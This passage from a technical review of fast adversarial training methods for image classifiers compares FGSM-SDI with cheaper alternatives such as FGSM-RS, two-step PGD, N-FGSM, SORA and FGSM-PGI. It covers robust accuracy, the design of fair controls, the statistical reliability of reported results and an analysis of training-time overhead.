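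| Two-step PGD training | 110 | 44.14 | 47.91 | +3.77 |
| Four-step PGD training | 110 | 44.60 | 47.91 | +3.31 |
| PGD-10 training | 110 | 48.93 | 47.91 | −1.02 |
| FGSM-RS, not collapsed | 30 | 42.92 | 46.21 | +3.29 |
| PGD-10 training | 30 | 46.83 | 46.21 | −0.62 |

The 48-point gap comes more from the collapse of FGSM-RS than from the quality of the generator's starting points. In their 2023 comparison of fast methods, Jia and colleagues tested another random start, which shifts each pixel value by +ε/2 or −ε/2 before a step of ε. The model trained this way stayed robust for all 110 epochs of the long schedule, and FGSM-SDI's lead over it is 5.5 points. On the 30-epoch schedule, where FGSM-RS doesn't collapse either, the lead is 3.3 points.

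Comparing the best checkpoints instead of the last ones doesn't fully remove the effect of the collapse. The best FGSM-RS checkpoint scored 37.07%, which puts FGSM-SDI 11.4 points ahead. But that checkpoint predates the collapse, when the learning rate was still high, while FGSM-SDI could benefit from the later learning rate cuts, which usually raise robust accuracy.

Averaging the classifier's weights over many updates can partly make up for a high learning rate. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), Jia, Zhang and colleagues found that averaging raised the best FGSM-RS checkpoint from 37.07% to 45.15%, although the run still collapsed later. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) reports 46.14% for the best FGSM-RS checkpoint, averaged over three runs. Pan, Li and Yao used weight averaging in their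 own method and may have used it for FGSM-RS too. FGSM-SDI is only 2.4 points above their figure, but weight averaging might also have improved FGSM-SDI.

Two-step PGD training is a better baseline for testing the generator than training with any random start because, like the generator, it gives the attack a second gradient. FGSM-SDI beats two-step PGD training by 3.8 points at the last checkpoint and 4.0 at the best. It also beats four-step PGD training, which computes twice as many attack gradients.

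### The step size in the two-step control

Jia and colleagues ran two-step PGD starting from zero perturbation, with steps of ε/2, or four brightness levels. A pixel value therefore changes by the full ε only if both gradients have the same sign, and otherwise returns to its original value.

The second gradient should give a better direction than the first, because the attack computes it after moving all the other pixels. In this control, though, the second step can only keep the first step's change or undo it. If the signs of the two gradients differ at a fifth of an image's 3,072 values, the attack leaves more than 600 values unchanged.

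FGSM-SDI uses a longer final step of ε, according to the 2023 comparison. If the generator shifts a pixel by +4 levels and the next gradient is negative, the pixel ends at −4 instead of 0. The table shows where a pixel ends under different step sizes, given a positive first gradient and a budget of eight levels:

| Attack | Offset where the attack computes the second gradient | Final offset if the second gradient is positive | Final offset if it is negative |
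|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step PGD, both steps 4 | +4 | +8 | 0 |
| Two-step PGD, both steps 8 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| Two-step PGD, both steps 12 | +8 | +8 | −4 |
| Two-step PGD, steps of 4 and then 8 | +4 | +8 | −4 |
| FGSM-SDI with a generated offset of +4 | +4 | +8 | −4 |

Doubling both steps to eight levels changes where the attack computes the second gradient but not where the pixel can end. The second gradient can push the pixel past its original value only if the second step is longer than the offset it starts from. A step of four levels followed by one of eight meets this condition, and it treats the pixel exactly as FGSM-SDI would with a generated offset of +4. In a comparison of these two attacks, the only difference would be the generator's choice of offsets.

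The clean accuracies also suggest that the published controls trained on weak attacks, since weaker training attacks usually give higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. At the last checkpoint, clean accuracy was 86.64% for two-step PGD training and 86.61% for four-step, compared with 85.25% for FGSM-SDI and 82.65% for PGD-10.

The four-step control limits movement even more tightly. Its steps are ε/4, or two levels, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all four steps go in the same direction, and a single reversal halves the final perturbation. This may be why two extra gradients added only 0.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy. PGD-10 with the settings of Rice and colleagues also takes steps of two levels, but its ten steps can move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other.

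A longer second step could therefore close part of the gap between two-step PGD and FGSM-SDI. But the version of FGSM-SDI whose generator receives only the signed gradient is evidence that step size doesn't explain the whole gap. It presumably used the same final step of ε, yet it scored 44.26% under AutoAttack, almost the same as two-step PGD training. Its generator could in principle learn to output a fixed offset of ε/2 along the gradient signs, which would reproduce the attack with steps of four and then eight levels. If that attack were much better than the published control, the generator could have learned it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the generator may have learned poor offsets instead.

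Andriushchenko and Flammarion came closest to testing the step size directly. They trained ResNet-18 for 30 epochs with three versions of two-step PGD, using five seeds for each. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the classifier's initial weights. They measured accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

| Start | Size of each step | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | ε/2 | 45.06 ± 0.44 |
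| Random | ε | 48.07 ± 0.52 |
| Zero | ε/2 | 48.43 ± 0.40 |

From a random start, doubling the step size added three points. Without that increase, the second gradient brought no improvement, since FGSM-RS reached 45.10% with only one. But the zero start with steps of ε/2, which Jia and colleagues used, did at least as well as the tuned random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say this configuration consistently performed best, though they give no figure for longer steps from zero and did not test unequal steps. Jia and colleagues therefore chose a reasonable control by the standards of the time, so tuning it is less likely to close the whole gap.

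These runs also suggest that the generator may add less robustness when training is short. Two-step PGD training finished only 1.6 points behind PGD-10 training, which reached 50.04%. On the 110-epoch schedule of Jia and colleagues, the gap was 5.8 points under PGD-50. The second gradient may be nearly sufficient in a short run and much less so in a long one. In their 30-epoch experiments, FGSM-SDI was 0.4 points behind PGD-10 training under PGD-50, but they did not include two-step PGD. If two-step PGD had trailed PGD-10 training by 1.6 points there too, the generator would have added only about one point.

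*Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through The Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2021) also shows how much the two-step baseline can vary. With a random start and 20 epochs of training, two-step PGD reached 41.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, no better than FGSM-RS at 41.87%. The step size may have been too small for a random start.

Attack success rates suggest that FGSM-SDI trains on stronger attacks than the two-step control. Jia and colleagues found that FGSM-SDI's attacks succeeded more often during training than the control's, even though they targeted a more robust classifier. PGD-10's attacks succeeded even more often. The rates don't show whether the generator or the longer final step made FGSM-SDI's attacks stronger.

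No published experiment appears to compare FGSM-SDI with a two-step attack that has the same final step, or with one that has tuned step sizes.

### How reliable the figures are

The main tables of Jia and colleagues give one number for each method and checkpoint, with no spread over seeds. They trained FGSM-SDI, FGSM-RS and PGD-10 several times on CIFAR-10, but plot only PGD-10 accuracy for those runs and leave out two-step PGD. The run-to-run variation in the gain under AutoAttack is therefore unknown.

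Other studies indicate how much accuracy is likely to vary between training runs. In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training*, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy over ten seeds was between 0.12 and 0.27 points for four methods at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a standard deviation of 0.58 points for FGSM-RS over five seeds. Even if each method had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. FGSM-SDI's lead of 3.8 points over two-step PGD training is more than four times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. By the same standard, the differences of 0.2 to 1.0 points between FGSM-SDI and PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 are too small to rank the two methods.

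The Tiny ImageNet results are less precise. Every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests that Jia and colleagues tested on 5,000 images instead of 10,000. At an accuracy of 17%, the standard error would then be about half a percentage point, so the one-point lead over PGD-10 training could also be due to chance.

Two later papers by the same first author, the 2023 comparison and the paper on prior-guided knowledge, repeat FGSM-SDI's accuracies to the second decimal place on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. New training runs would almost never match so exactly, so these figures must come from the original experiments and add no independent evidence.

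Some competing methods' figures did change, by more than the generator's estimated gain. For FGSM with the GradAlign penalty on Tiny ImageNet, Jia and colleagues reported 4.34% under AutoAttack in 2022 and 14.28% in 2023. The 2023 figure is slightly above FGSM-SDI's 14.10% at the last checkpoint. Pan and colleagues tested the same method and got 16.05% at the best checkpoint and 0.00% at the last. A large lead over a weak baseline may therefore reflect how carefully the researchers tuned the baseline more than how well their own method works.

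No one appears to have independently replicated FGSM-SDI. Pan and colleagues used the same classifier and 110-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 and averaged over three runs, but they didn't include FGSM-SDI. Several of their figures for other methods are identical to those of Jia and colleagues, so they probably copied those figures rather than repeating the training.

Independent results support some of the numbers reported alongside the generator's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 42.80% under AutoAttack for FGSM-RS after 30 epochs, and Jia and colleagues reported 42.92%. Pan and colleagues got within 0.3 points of the published AutoAttack accuracy for FGSM-PGI, a prior-guided method that also has Jia as first author. These matches make a gross error in the evaluation less likely, but they don't test the generator.

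### Controls for a fair test

A fair test would train every method with the same classifier, data, schedule and number of attack gradients. The generator has several parts that could each account for the gain, and different controls separate them:

| Control | What a lead for FGSM-SDI would show |
|---|---|
| Two-step PGD with tuned step sizes | The generator is better than the best simple use of two gradients |
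| Fixed offset of ε/2 along the gradient signs, then a step of ε | The offsets need to vary between pixels or images |
| Offsets of random size along the gradient signs, then a step of ε | Learned offsets are better than random variety |
| Generator frozen at its random initial weights | Training the generator matters |
| Generator trained for ten epochs, then frozen | The generator has to keep adapting to the classifier |

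All five controls compute two attack gradients per image, and those with a fixed or random offset need no second network. Jia and colleagues believe that variety explains FGSM-SDI's lead over two-step PGD, and the control with random sizes would test this. If random sizes did as well as the generator, the generator would be unnecessary.

Researchers should tune the sizes of the two steps separately and try both a zero and a random start. Longer steps are not always better, since Wong and colleagues saw no further gain beyond 10/255 in single-step training. FGSM-SDI's step size and update interval need as much tuning as the controls, and researchers should choose all these settings on images used in neither training nor the final test.

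The best start for two-step PGD may also change with the budget. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got their best result by starting from zero. At 16/255, the same method averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others didn't. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training* reports that two-step PGD resists collapse at larger budgets and attributes this to the random start. If FGSM-SDI is compared only with the zero start at 16/255, any advantage it shows could therefore come from a poor choice of control rather than from the generator.

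Each method needs several seeds, with the mean and spread reported for both the last and the best checkpoint. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then with five runs per method the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.3 points. That is small enough to detect the one-point gain that the 30-epoch results suggest.

The final measurement should use AutoAttack on the full test set, because adding steps to ordinary PGD is no substitute.

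## Counting the training overhead

Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 takes 83 minutes with FGSM-SDI, compared with 51 minutes for FGSM-RS and 265 for PGD-10. Of the 32 minutes that FGSM-SDI adds to FGSM-RS, about 26 are spent on the second attack gradient and about six on the generator. The generator adds little time because it is small and rarely updated. With large images or frequent updates, it can take much longer.

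### Predicting training time from classifier passes

Jia and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single Nvidia V100 graphics card, so their times are directly comparable. FGSM-RS uses two classifier passes per batch and takes about 51 minutes to train for 110 epochs, so each pass accounts for about 25.5 minutes of the run.

FGSM-SDI needs three passes on most batches, two for attack gradients and one for the weight update. A generator update needs two more passes, one to build an attack with the old generator weights and one to carry the loss gradient back through the classifier to the generator. Updating the generator on every *k*-th batch therefore takes an average of 3 + 2/*k* passes per batch, or 3.1 at the usual *k* = 20.

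| Training method | Passes per batch | Predicted minutes | Reported minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 51 (used to set the scale) | 51 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 76.5 | 77 |
| FGSM-SDI | 3.1 | 79 | 83 |
| Four-step PGD | 5 | 127.5 | 119 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 280.5 | 265 |

The prediction is almost exact for two-step PGD and 6–7% too high for the longer attacks. One likely reason is that loading the images and updating the weights happen once per batch, however many steps the attack has. A straight line fitted to the times of the four methods without a generator gives 23.7 minutes per attack gradient and 27.3 minutes for everything else, and it matches all four times to within about three minutes.

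The same scale works for the short cyclic schedule. It predicts that thirty epochs should take 14 minutes with FGSM-RS, 23 with FGSM-SDI and 72 with PGD-10. Jia and colleagues reported 15, 23 and 71 minutes.

### Where the extra 32 minutes go

Two-step PGD training computes the same number of attack gradients, so subtracting its time from FGSM-SDI's isolates the time that the generator adds:

| Part of the overhead | Minutes | How the estimate is made |
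|---|---|---|
| Second attack gradient | 26 | Two-step PGD minus FGSM-RS |
| Classifier passes during generator updates | 2.5 | Two passes of 25.5 minutes, on one batch in 20 |
| Running and training the generator itself | 3.5 | Remainder |
| Total | 32 | FGSM-SDI minus FGSM-RS |

This split assumes that an attack gradient takes the same time in both methods and that the code follows the published algorithm. The reported times are rounded to whole minutes, so a difference between two of them can be off by a minute. Using the fitted line instead of the measured time for two-step PGD raises the generator's share from six minutes to about eight.

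The training times for other update intervals support the estimate of two passes per update. Raising *k* from 1 to 20 removes 95% of the generator updates, which should save 48.5 minutes of classifier passes. The reported training time fell by 51 minutes, from 134 to 83. At *k* = 1, FGSM-SDI would take longer than four-step PGD training.

A smaller generator would therefore save little time with ResNet-18, since even one that ran instantly would make training only about 4% faster. Leaving out the gradient at the unaltered image would save far more, but a generator given only the image doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting.

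### Few weights but many multiplications

Nearly all of the generator's weights and multiplications are in its residual block. A 3×3 convolution has nine weights for every pair of input and output channels, which gives this breakdown if the block contains the usual two convolutions:

| Part | Convolution weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 6 to 64 channels | 3,456 | 3.5 million |
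| Residual block, two convolutions with 64 channels | 73,728 | 75.5 million |
| Last convolution, 64 to 3 channels | 1,728 | 1.8 million |
| Whole generator | 78,912 | 80.8 million |
| ResNet-18, usual CIFAR version | 11.2 million | 555 million |

If the block had only one convolution, the generator would have about 42,000 weights and need 43 million multiplications. The ResNet-18 figures are for the version that most CIFAR experiments use, which keeps the full 32-by-32 resolution through its first group of layers.

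The generator has 0.7% as many weights as ResNet-18 but needs 14.5% as many multiplications for a forward pass, because it works at full resolution throughout. About three quarters of ResNet-18's weights are in its last group of layers, where the image has shrunk to 4 by 4 positions, so the network applies each of those weights only 16 times, while the generator applies each of its weights 1,024 times. The generator's residual block does as much arithmetic as half of ResNet-18's first group of layers, which contains four convolutions of the same shape as those in the block.

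Even the multiplication count seems to underestimate the generator's running time. A backward run takes roughly twice as long as a forward run, so the forward part of a 25.5-minute pass takes about 8.5 minutes. If the generator took 14.5% of that time, in line with its multiplication count, running it on every batch would take 1.2 minutes, but the measured remainder is about 3.5 minutes.

Memory traffic could explain the gap. Graphics cards often spend more time moving intermediate values than multiplying them, and the generator's convolutions produce about 36% as many of these values as ResNet-18's. Applied to the 8.5 minutes, that percentage gives about three minutes, which is close to the remainder. Jia and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of the running time, so confirming this would require a profiler, a tool that times each operation.

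### Other classifiers and datasets

FGSM-SDI takes about a third as long as PGD-10 training in every published comparison. Its ratio to FGSM-RS varies more:

| Data and classifier | FGSM-RS | FGSM-SDI | PGD-10 | FGSM-SDI relative to FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51 min | 83 min | 265 min | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 348 min | 533 min | 1,914 min | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55 or 70 min | 99 min | 284 min | 1.80 or 1.41 |
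| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 339 min | 565 min | 1,833 min | 1.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 44.5 h | 66.8 h | 211.2 h | 1.50 |

Based on the pass count alone, the ratio should be 1.55 at *k* = 20, and the generator's own computation should raise it slightly. With WRN-34-10 the ratio stays close to 1.55 because the classifier needs about 6.7 billion multiplications per image, and the generator adds only 1.2% to that. The 2023 comparison by Jia and colleagues lists 9.4 hours for this run instead of 533 minutes, which would raise the ratio to 1.62. Neither the number of multiplications nor memory traffic explains the extra half hour.

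The CIFAR-100 times are harder to explain. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, and its extra classes enlarge only the classifier's last layer, so training should take almost the same time. But FGSM-SDI took 19% longer than on CIFAR-10, and PGD-10 training took 7% longer. For FGSM-RS, the 2022 figure is 70 minutes and the 2023 figure is 55. The 2023 figure is more plausible because it is 8% above the CIFAR-10 time, close to the 7% increase for PGD-10. These differences suggest that other jobs on the machine, or changes to the code, affected some of the measurements.

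On ImageNet, the reported ratio is almost exactly 1.5, which leaves no time for the generator. This is surprising because the generator should add relatively more computation there. ResNet-50 quickly shrinks a 224-by-224 image to 56 by 56 positions, and its forward pass needs about 4 billion multiplications. The published generator would also need about 4 billion at full resolution. On this basis, FGSM-SDI should take about 77 hours, ten more than reported. Jia and colleagues may have used a different generator or run it at lower resolution, but their description mentions neither.

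For classifiers that shrink their input early, running the generator on a smaller version of the image would save time, but a similar change made L2L's training less stable.

### Why L2L is slower

L2L, which trains a generator to produce the whole perturbation, has a much larger overhead than FGSM-SDI. Jiang and colleagues measured the time per epoch with WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, using one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card:

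| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Relative to ordinary training | Share of PGD-10 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 106.5 | 1.0 | 8% |
| L2L, image only | 293.7 | 2.8 | 22% |
| L2L, image and gradient | 617.5 | 5.8 | 47% |
| L2L, two-step version | 805.1 | 7.6 | 61% |
| PGD-10 training | 1,310.8 | 12.3 | 100% |

The training times on CIFAR-100 are within 6% of these. With the same type of classifier, FGSM-SDI takes 28% as long as PGD-10 training, which is less than half the share for two-step L2L, even though both compute two attack gradients per image.

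L2L's larger generator needs about a quarter as many multiplications as WRN-34-10, and Jiang and colleagues update it on every batch rather than once every 20 batches. Their slimmer generator cut the gradient version's time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds.

The generator's size and update frequency don't explain all of the extra time. L2L can use the same backward run to update both networks, so the gradient version should need only two classifier passes per batch, plus the generator's own computation, but it took as much time as 5.8 classifier passes. Using separate backward runs to update the two networks would account for some of the difference.

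Another possible cause is differentiation through the gradient that the generator receives. This gradient depends on the classifier's weights, and tracking that dependence requires second derivatives, which take much longer to compute. FGSM-SDI avoids the problem because no gradient passes through the sign function. Jiang and colleagues don't say how their code handles it, but it is worth checking in any generator that takes raw gradients as input, because treating the gradient as a constant could save a lot of time.

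### Memory

Neither Jia and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report how much memory their generator methods use. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured time and peak memory for more than twenty training methods, none of which has a generator. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, FGSM-RS needed 1.39 GB and PGD training 1.30 GB. Extra attack steps don't raise the peak because each step can reuse the memory of the one before.

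A generator raises peak memory use. Its weights take up only about 0.3 MB, but updating it requires keeping its intermediate values in memory along with the classifier's. The outputs of its convolutions alone take about 0.1 GB for a batch of 128 CIFAR images, and batch normalisation and ReLU could double or triple that. FGSM-SDI would therefore probably need somewhat more memory than PGD-10 training, although it takes a third of the time. Updating the generator less often saves time but doesn't lower the peak, because each update needs the full amount of memory.

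For 224-by-224 images, the same convolution outputs would take about 5 GB per batch of 128. But FGSM-SDI doesn't need to store a perturbation for every training image, as some prior-guided methods do. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that storing these perturbations limits the use of its epoch-based methods on ImageNet.

### Tuning and added code

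The published training times don't include the search for settings. The six runs that Jia and colleagues used to choose the interval *k* took 570 minutes in total, more than two PGD-10 runs. Someone who repeated that search would have to train at least three classifiers to save time over PGD-10. Reusing *k* = 20 avoids most of this extra training, since accuracy depends little on *k*.

Choosing the generator's learning rate and optimiser could take more work, because Jia and colleagues don't report them. FGSM-RS also needs tuning, and a badly chosen step size can make it collapse, but each trial takes less time. Wong and colleagues compared step sizes in runs of about 12 minutes each. They kept the runs this short with a cyclic learning rate, which reduces the number of epochs needed, and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers. FGSM-SDI has been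 tested with a cyclic learning rate, but there appear to be no published results with mixed precision. The generator's gradients are small, so they could round to zero in 16-bit arithmetic unless the program scales them up first.

The additional code is short but easy to get wrong. On batches without a generator update, the program should run the generator without storing intermediate values, or it will waste memory. The program also has to save both networks and their optimisers so an interrupted run can resume.

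Batch normalisation needs particular care because the classifier processes unaltered, shifted and fully attacked images in the same iteration. Each run can change the averages that the normalisation layers store for use at test time, so programmers have to decide which runs should update them. The generator is discarded after training, so the finished classifier needs none of this extra code and its predictions take no extra time.

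### Estimating the overhead for another model

Two short measurements are enough to estimate the training time of FGSM-SDI. Let *P* be the time for one classifier pass and *F* the time for one forward run of the generator, both for the same number of batches. If the generator's backward run takes twice as long as its forward run, the total is:

$$T_{\text{SDI}} = \left(3+\frac{2}{k}\right)P + \left(1+\frac{3}{k}\right)F$$

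The first term counts the classifier passes. The second counts one forward run of the generator on every batch and, on every *k*-th batch, another forward run and a backward run. FGSM-RS takes 2*P*, so the ratio between the two methods is:

$$\frac{T_{\text{SDI}}}{T_{\text{RS}}} = 1.5 + \frac{1}{k} + \frac{F}{2P}\left(1+\frac{3}{k}\right)$$

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *P* is 25.5 minutes, and the reported time at *k* = 20 gives an *F* of 3.4 minutes. With these two values, the formula predicts the times for the other intervals to within about 5%:

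| Interval *k* | Predicted minutes | Reported minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 134 |
| 2 | 111 | 106 |
| 10 | 86 | 84 |
| 20 | 83 (used to set *F*) | 83 |
| 30 | 82 | 82 |
| 40 | 81 | 81 |

Timing a few hundred batches of ordinary training after a short warm-up gives *P*, and timing the generator alone on the same number of batches gives *F*. Graphics cards work in the background, so the program must wait for them to finish before it stops the timer.

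Suppose an epoch of ordinary training takes 60 seconds and running the generator on every batch takes 5 seconds. At *k* = 20, FGSM-SDI would then take 3.1 × 60 + 1.15 × 5 seconds, or about 192 seconds per epoch. FGSM-RS would take 120 seconds, two-step PGD training 180 and PGD-10 training 660.

The formula counts an attack gradient as taking as long as a weight update. An attack needs gradients only for the pixels, so a program that skips the weight gradients can shorten each attack pass by up to about a third. PGD-10 would gain more from this than FGSM-SDI because a larger share of its passes are attack passes. With the full saving, PGD-10 would need the equivalent of 7.7 passes instead of 11, and FGSM-SDI 2.4 instead of 3.1, before counting the generator. FGSM-SDI would still be about three times as fast as PGD-10.

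Small differences in measured training time are unreliable. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a variant of FGSM-RS designed to make training smoother finished 4% sooner than FGSM-RS, although it used more memory. The generator's computation takes about 4% of FGSM-SDI's training time, so measuring it reliably would require repeated runs on an otherwise idle machine.

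## Choosing between a generator and cheaper ways to train

FGSM-SDI needs slightly more than three classifier passes per batch. Several methods without a generator need two or three, and some of them are at least as robust on CIFAR-10. The most successful ones pair a simple starting point with an extra loss term, absent from FGSM-SDI, that smooths the classifier's response to small changes.

### Random starts, wider noise and adaptive steps

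The alternative that takes the least compute is to keep the random start and tune the step size. In their 2023 comparison, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 110 epochs with three kinds of noise and found that none of them collapsed with a suitable step size. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.29% with normally distributed noise, 42.20% with uniform noise and 42.37% with a shift of +ε/2 or −ε/2 followed by a step of ε. FGSM-RS also uses a uniform start but ended at 0.00% elsewhere in the same comparison, so the outcome depends heavily on the step size.

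N-FGSM makes the noise wider and stops clipping the result. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, treat the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image that comes before the attack and doesn't count towards its budget:

$$x_{\text{N-FGSM}} = x+\eta+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{U}(-k,k)^d,\quad k=2\varepsilon,\quad \alpha=\varepsilon$$

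With a budget of 8/255, the noise can shift a pixel value by up to 16 levels, and the step adds or subtracts another eight. The largest possible change is therefore 24 levels, three times the eight allowed to an attacker at test time.

Clipping would undo much of the attack. Suppose the noise shifts a pixel by +14 and the step then moves it by −8, leaving it at +6. With clipping to ±8, the noise alone would put the pixel at +8, so the step would change the result by only two levels. If the step were positive, the pixel would end at +8 with or without it. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping makes the training perturbations more like plain noise. At 8/255, clipping clearly reduced robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with stronger noise.

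These results conflict with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. If the noise and the gradient's sign are unrelated, N-FGSM typically changes a pixel value by about 12 levels, compared with seven for FGSM-RS. Yet N-FGSM did not collapse in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, and it matched or exceeded the robustness of the GradAlign penalty with about a third of the computation. In the same experiments, FGSM-RS failed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 even though the runs lasted only 30 epochs, so a short schedule does not reliably prevent failure.

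SORA, from Teymourian and colleagues, also starts from noise but adapts the step during training. It keeps a running average, *v*, of how well the gradient at the start predicts the gradient at the attacked image. If the gradient doesn't change at all, *v* is 1, and it falls as the loss surface becomes more curved. The largest allowed step for the next batch is

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)\quad\text{for } v<1$$

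and 2ε otherwise. For each pixel value, SORA then draws a step at random between 0 and α\*. With a budget of 8/255, α\* is 16 levels as long as *v* is above about 0.68, and it drops to about ten levels at *v* = 0.5. The calculation reuses gradients that training computes anyway, so SORA needs only two passes per batch.

On CIFAR-10, α\* stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, and the adaptation made little difference. On PathMNIST, a medical dataset, it changed constantly. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, with TissueMNIST as a second medical dataset:

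| Training method | Passes per batch | CIFAR-10 (%) | PathMNIST (%) | TissueMNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2 | 14.15 | 1.50 | 0.06 |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 43.96 | 9.15 | 48.40 |
| SORA | 2 | 43.97 | 38.94 | 47.36 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 42.24 | 42.36 | 47.15 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 46.46 | 48.41 | 48.66 |

N-FGSM and SORA perform about equally well on CIFAR-10, and both beat two-step PGD, which takes longer. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM fails and SORA works, but two-step PGD does better than both. The gap is wider for a small vision transformer on the same data, where two-step PGD reaches 43.09% and SORA 25.74%. A second attack gradient can therefore be worth the extra training time on difficult data. This is mildly encouraging for FGSM-SDI, which also uses two gradients, but two-step PGD does so without a generator.

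SORA isn't always the better of the two cheap methods. With a wide network on Tiny ImageNet, it reached 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%.

### Starting from earlier perturbations

FGSM-PGI gets its starts from the training run's own history. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* describes three versions. FGSM-BP starts from the perturbations of the previous batch, which belong to different images. FGSM-EP starts from the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch. FGSM-MEP, the version that most later comparisons call FGSM-PGI, adds a running total of each image's past gradient signs. In epoch *t*, it computes

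$$r_t=\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta_t,y;\theta)\big),\qquad \delta_t=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_t+\alpha\, r_t\big]$$

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\, m_t+r_t,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big[\eta_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(m_{t+1})\big]$$

The classifier trains on δₜ, and the program stores the running total *m* and the next starting point η for every training image. The published settings are α = ε and μ = 0.3.

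With μ = 0.3, the running total has no effect in these formulas. Past signs contribute at most 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + …, or about 0.43, while the current sign contributes 1. So *m* always has the current sign (unless a gradient is exactly zero), and the next start equals the current perturbation, just as in FGSM-EP. Yet FGSM-MEP ended at 49.00% under AutoAttack and FGSM-EP at 46.83%. Either the code accumulates something other than signs, or the two runs differed for another reason. Using the formulas with μ at or below 0.5 should give the FGSM-EP result.

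Starting from the previous epoch's perturbation also limits where the attack can go. If a pixel's offset was +8 at the end of the last epoch and its gradient is now negative, a step of eight levels only brings the offset back to 0. The attack then leaves that pixel unchanged, although the gradient points towards −8. A generator can choose a smaller starting offset, so that the same step takes it below 0.

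The paper also gives a theoretical argument that the prior-guided start converges faster than a random one. The argument assumes that the attack's step has a Euclidean length of at most ε. But changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by ε makes a step about 55ε long before clipping, so the argument has little bearing on the method in practice.

Storing a starting perturbation for every image takes a lot of memory, and Pan and colleagues found that it may not be necessary. Training programs usually crop and flip each image at random, so a stored perturbation is rarely applied to the same version of the image it was computed from. When Pan and colleagues tested the effect of this, the stored perturbations fooled the classifier about equally often on original and altered images, while ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect on altered images. The stored start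 therefore acts as a universal perturbation, one that works across many inputs.

Their method, FGSM-UAP, shares perturbations among images. It can keep one for the whole dataset, one for each class, or a set of 50 to 300 from which a small network picks based on the image's features. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.45% with one shared perturbation, 48.74% with ten (one per class) and 49.19% with 50. In their runs, FGSM-PGI, which keeps a separate start for each of the 50,000 images, reached 48.76%, about the same as ten shared perturbations. This also casts doubt on whether the generator's image-specific starts help, at least for classifiers trained with a smoothing term, as all of these were.

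### Smoothing the classifier

That smoothing term accounts for most of the success of FGSM-PGI. It compares the classifier's outputs *f* at the start and at the finished adversarial example, and training minimises

$$\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta;\theta)-f(x+\eta;\theta)\big\|_2^2,\qquad \lambda=10$$

If a classifier's outputs change little between the two points, its loss surface is flatter between them, which makes a single attack step more reliable. Adding the term raised FGSM-PGI's final accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.26% to 49.00%. It also increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes, because the weight update has to run the classifier on a second set of images.

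The same paper tested the smoothing term with the random start of FGSM-RS, which collapses without it. The run stayed robust and finished at 46.80%. The prior-guided start therefore adds about two points, compared with nearly six for the smoothing term.

FGSM-LAW, the method that Jia and colleagues propose in their 2023 comparison, drops the stored perturbations. It starts from a random shift of ±ε/2 and uses this smoothing term:

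$$\frac{\lambda}{\|\delta-\eta\|_2^2}\Big(\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x+\eta)\big\|_2^2+\big\|f_F(x+\delta)-f_F(x+\eta)\big\|_2^2\Big),\qquad \lambda=12$$

Here *f*_F stands for the classifier's internal features. Dividing by the squared distance between the two points turns the change in output into a slope, so the term penalises steepness regardless of the step's length. FGSM-LAW also uses Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each image, and a selective form of weight averaging.

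| Training method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shift of ±ε/2 | 86.82 | 42.37 | 51 |
| With the smoothing term | 82.97 | 48.05 | 73 |
| With the smoothing term and Cutout | 82.55 | 48.63 | 80 |
| With the smoothing term and weight averaging | 82.56 | 48.80 | 74 |
| With all three (FGSM-LAW) | 81.34 | 49.22 | 81 |

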